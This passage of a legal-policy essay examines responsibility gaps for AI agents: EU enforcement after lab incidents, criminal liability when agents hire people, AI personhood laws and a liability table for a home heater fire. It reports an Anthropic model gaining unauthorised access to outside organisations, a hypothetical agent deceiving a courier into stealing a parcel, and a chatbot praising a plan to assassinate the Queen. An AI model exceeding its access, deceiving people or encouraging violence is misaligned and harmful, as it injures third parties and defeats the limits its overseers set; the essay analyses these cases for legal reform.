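
A regulator, unlike a court hearing a claim for damages, can demand explanations before any victim has sued. The Commission's AI Office used this power in October 2026, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the move as the first enforcement test of the AI Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, describes requests for information about the attack on Hugging Face and about an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had both volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

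*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could begin as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act doesn't apply. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far it reaches, and that some think its research exemption covers tests like these. The argument fits OpenAI's case fairly well, since most of its agents ran on a research model that it never planned to release. If the argument succeeds, a company could be fined for a product with weak safeguards but not for a more dangerous experiment that escapes from its laboratory. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing would deal with this.

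Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. These allegations are about what the company knew and did, so a court could assess them without deciding whether the AI agents themselves were responsible.

### Crimes without a guilty mind

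Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. Joshua Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, published in April 2026, examines what happens when an AI agent carries out the act and hires people to help. Hiring people this way is already technically possible. On a website called RentAHuman, one agent advertised for someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona.

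Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to find second-hand laptops as cheaply as possible. The agent hires a courier to pick up a parcel from a stranger's porch and tells him it is a customer's return. The law treats the agent as software, which has no mind. The courier thinks he is doing an ordinary job, and the owner never asked for anything illegal. So perhaps nobody is guilty of theft, although a human manager who had done the same would be. This fits Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap almost exactly.

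There is no responsibility gap if the owner told the AI agent to steal. The courier is then what lawyers call an innocent agent, and the law treats the owner as the thief. Krook's other scenarios make that harder to prove. In one, the user is anonymous, so nobody can establish what they intended. In another, a user instructs a team of AI agents, which hire people who each know only a small part of the plan.

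Recklessness covers some of the remaining cases. Suppose the owner knew the agent had done the same thing a month earlier but left it running. Under English law, a person can be guilty of criminal damage by knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, but theft requires dishonesty and an intention to deprive someone of their property permanently. If the courier broke a gate on the way in, it might therefore be easier to convict the owner of criminal damage to the gate than of theft of the laptop.

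An AI system can also encourage a crime. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a companion chatbot that he planned to assassinate the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". Police later caught him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook thinks a person who gave such encouragement would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English courts accept even slight encouragement. They also require an intention to encourage, and a case against the chatbot would fail on that requirement. Chail was still guilty of what he did, so at most the encourager's share of the responsibility was missing.

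Krook proposes making users and the people they hire strictly liable for commonly known risks, and developers liable for wider dangers to the public. He also proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards. This offence seems the best of his proposals, because it punishes people for something they chose to do. Strict criminal liability would close the gap by convicting people who may have done nothing wrong, so Danaher's worry about scapegoats applies. In the United States, a group of senators from both parties wants civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI models that are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

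### Legal personhood for AI

A legislature could instead make an AI system a legal person, so that victims could sue it. Lawmakers in the United States have mostly opposed this. Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, proposed in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or serving as company directors.

Such laws prevent a company from setting up an agent with no money and telling victims to sue it. They don't help someone harmed by an agent with no owner, but a court might be able to seize that agent's assets as abandoned property without treating the agent as a legal person.

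### The heater under each rule

The table shows how these rules would apply to the heater fire if each rule was in force where the fire happened and both products went on sale after the new EU date.

| Rule | Who pays or answers | Is fault needed? | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with California's ban on blaming the machine | The maker, the developer or the parent, if careless | Yes | The whole loss, if all three were reasonably careful |
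| EU product liability | The maker, the developer or both | No, but a product must be defective | Property used only for work, and defects that nobody could have discovered |
| Oversight duties in the EU AI Act | Probably nobody | No, only a breach of the duty | The neighbour's loss |
| A scheme like the UK's for self-driving cars | The insurer pays, and an authorised company answers to a regulator | Not for payment | Everything at present, since no such scheme exists for heaters |
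| An Accountable Officer | Nobody in a private home, but a named official if a housing authority ran the agent | Not for having to answer | Compensation |
| Criminal law | The parent or a manager, in an extreme case | Yes, and usually more than ordinary carelessness | Harm from several small mistakes |

The AI Act has little effect here because a home agent that runs a heater is unlikely to count as high-risk. The parent also has no duties under the Act, because its definition of a deployer, quoted by Taylor Wessing, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities.

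### Whether compensation closes the gap

If the maker's insurer pays the full €60,000 for the neighbour's repairs, one could argue that no responsibility gap remains, since the neighbour has recovered the loss and the company that could have prevented it has paid through its insurer.

This argument is partly right, because many victims need money more than anything else, and the prospect of paying can make companies more careful. If adding a readable warning to 100,000 heaters costs ten cents each, the maker spends €10,000 to avoid a €60,000 claim. Liability can therefore reduce the active responsibility gap. The effect is weaker if the insurer charges the same premium with or without the warning.

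But the payment doesn't show that anyone was at fault, because the EU directive doesn't require the neighbour to prove fault. It also won't satisfy people who want someone punished. And if the insurer settles quickly, the neighbour may never find out why the heater came on in an empty room.

In Moffatt's case, for example, an Air Canada representative admitted before the hearing that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. This was a partial answer, without any payment. The tribunal later ordered the airline to pay, but the airline still did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was or why the chatbot had been wrong.

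Fear of liability can also make companies say less, since an explanation may become evidence against them. British Columbia reduced this problem for apologies in 2006 with a law under which an apology does not count as an admission of fault. A similar rule for explanations would be harder to justify, because victims often need the facts in them to prove their claims.

The UK's scheme for self-driving cars avoids some of this conflict by giving the tasks to different parties. The insurer pays, the inspectors find out what happened, and the regulator can penalise the company. After the heater fire, an investigator might establish that the fire began at the heater, but would need the agent's records to learn why the heater was on. The AI Act requires deployers to keep such records for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems.
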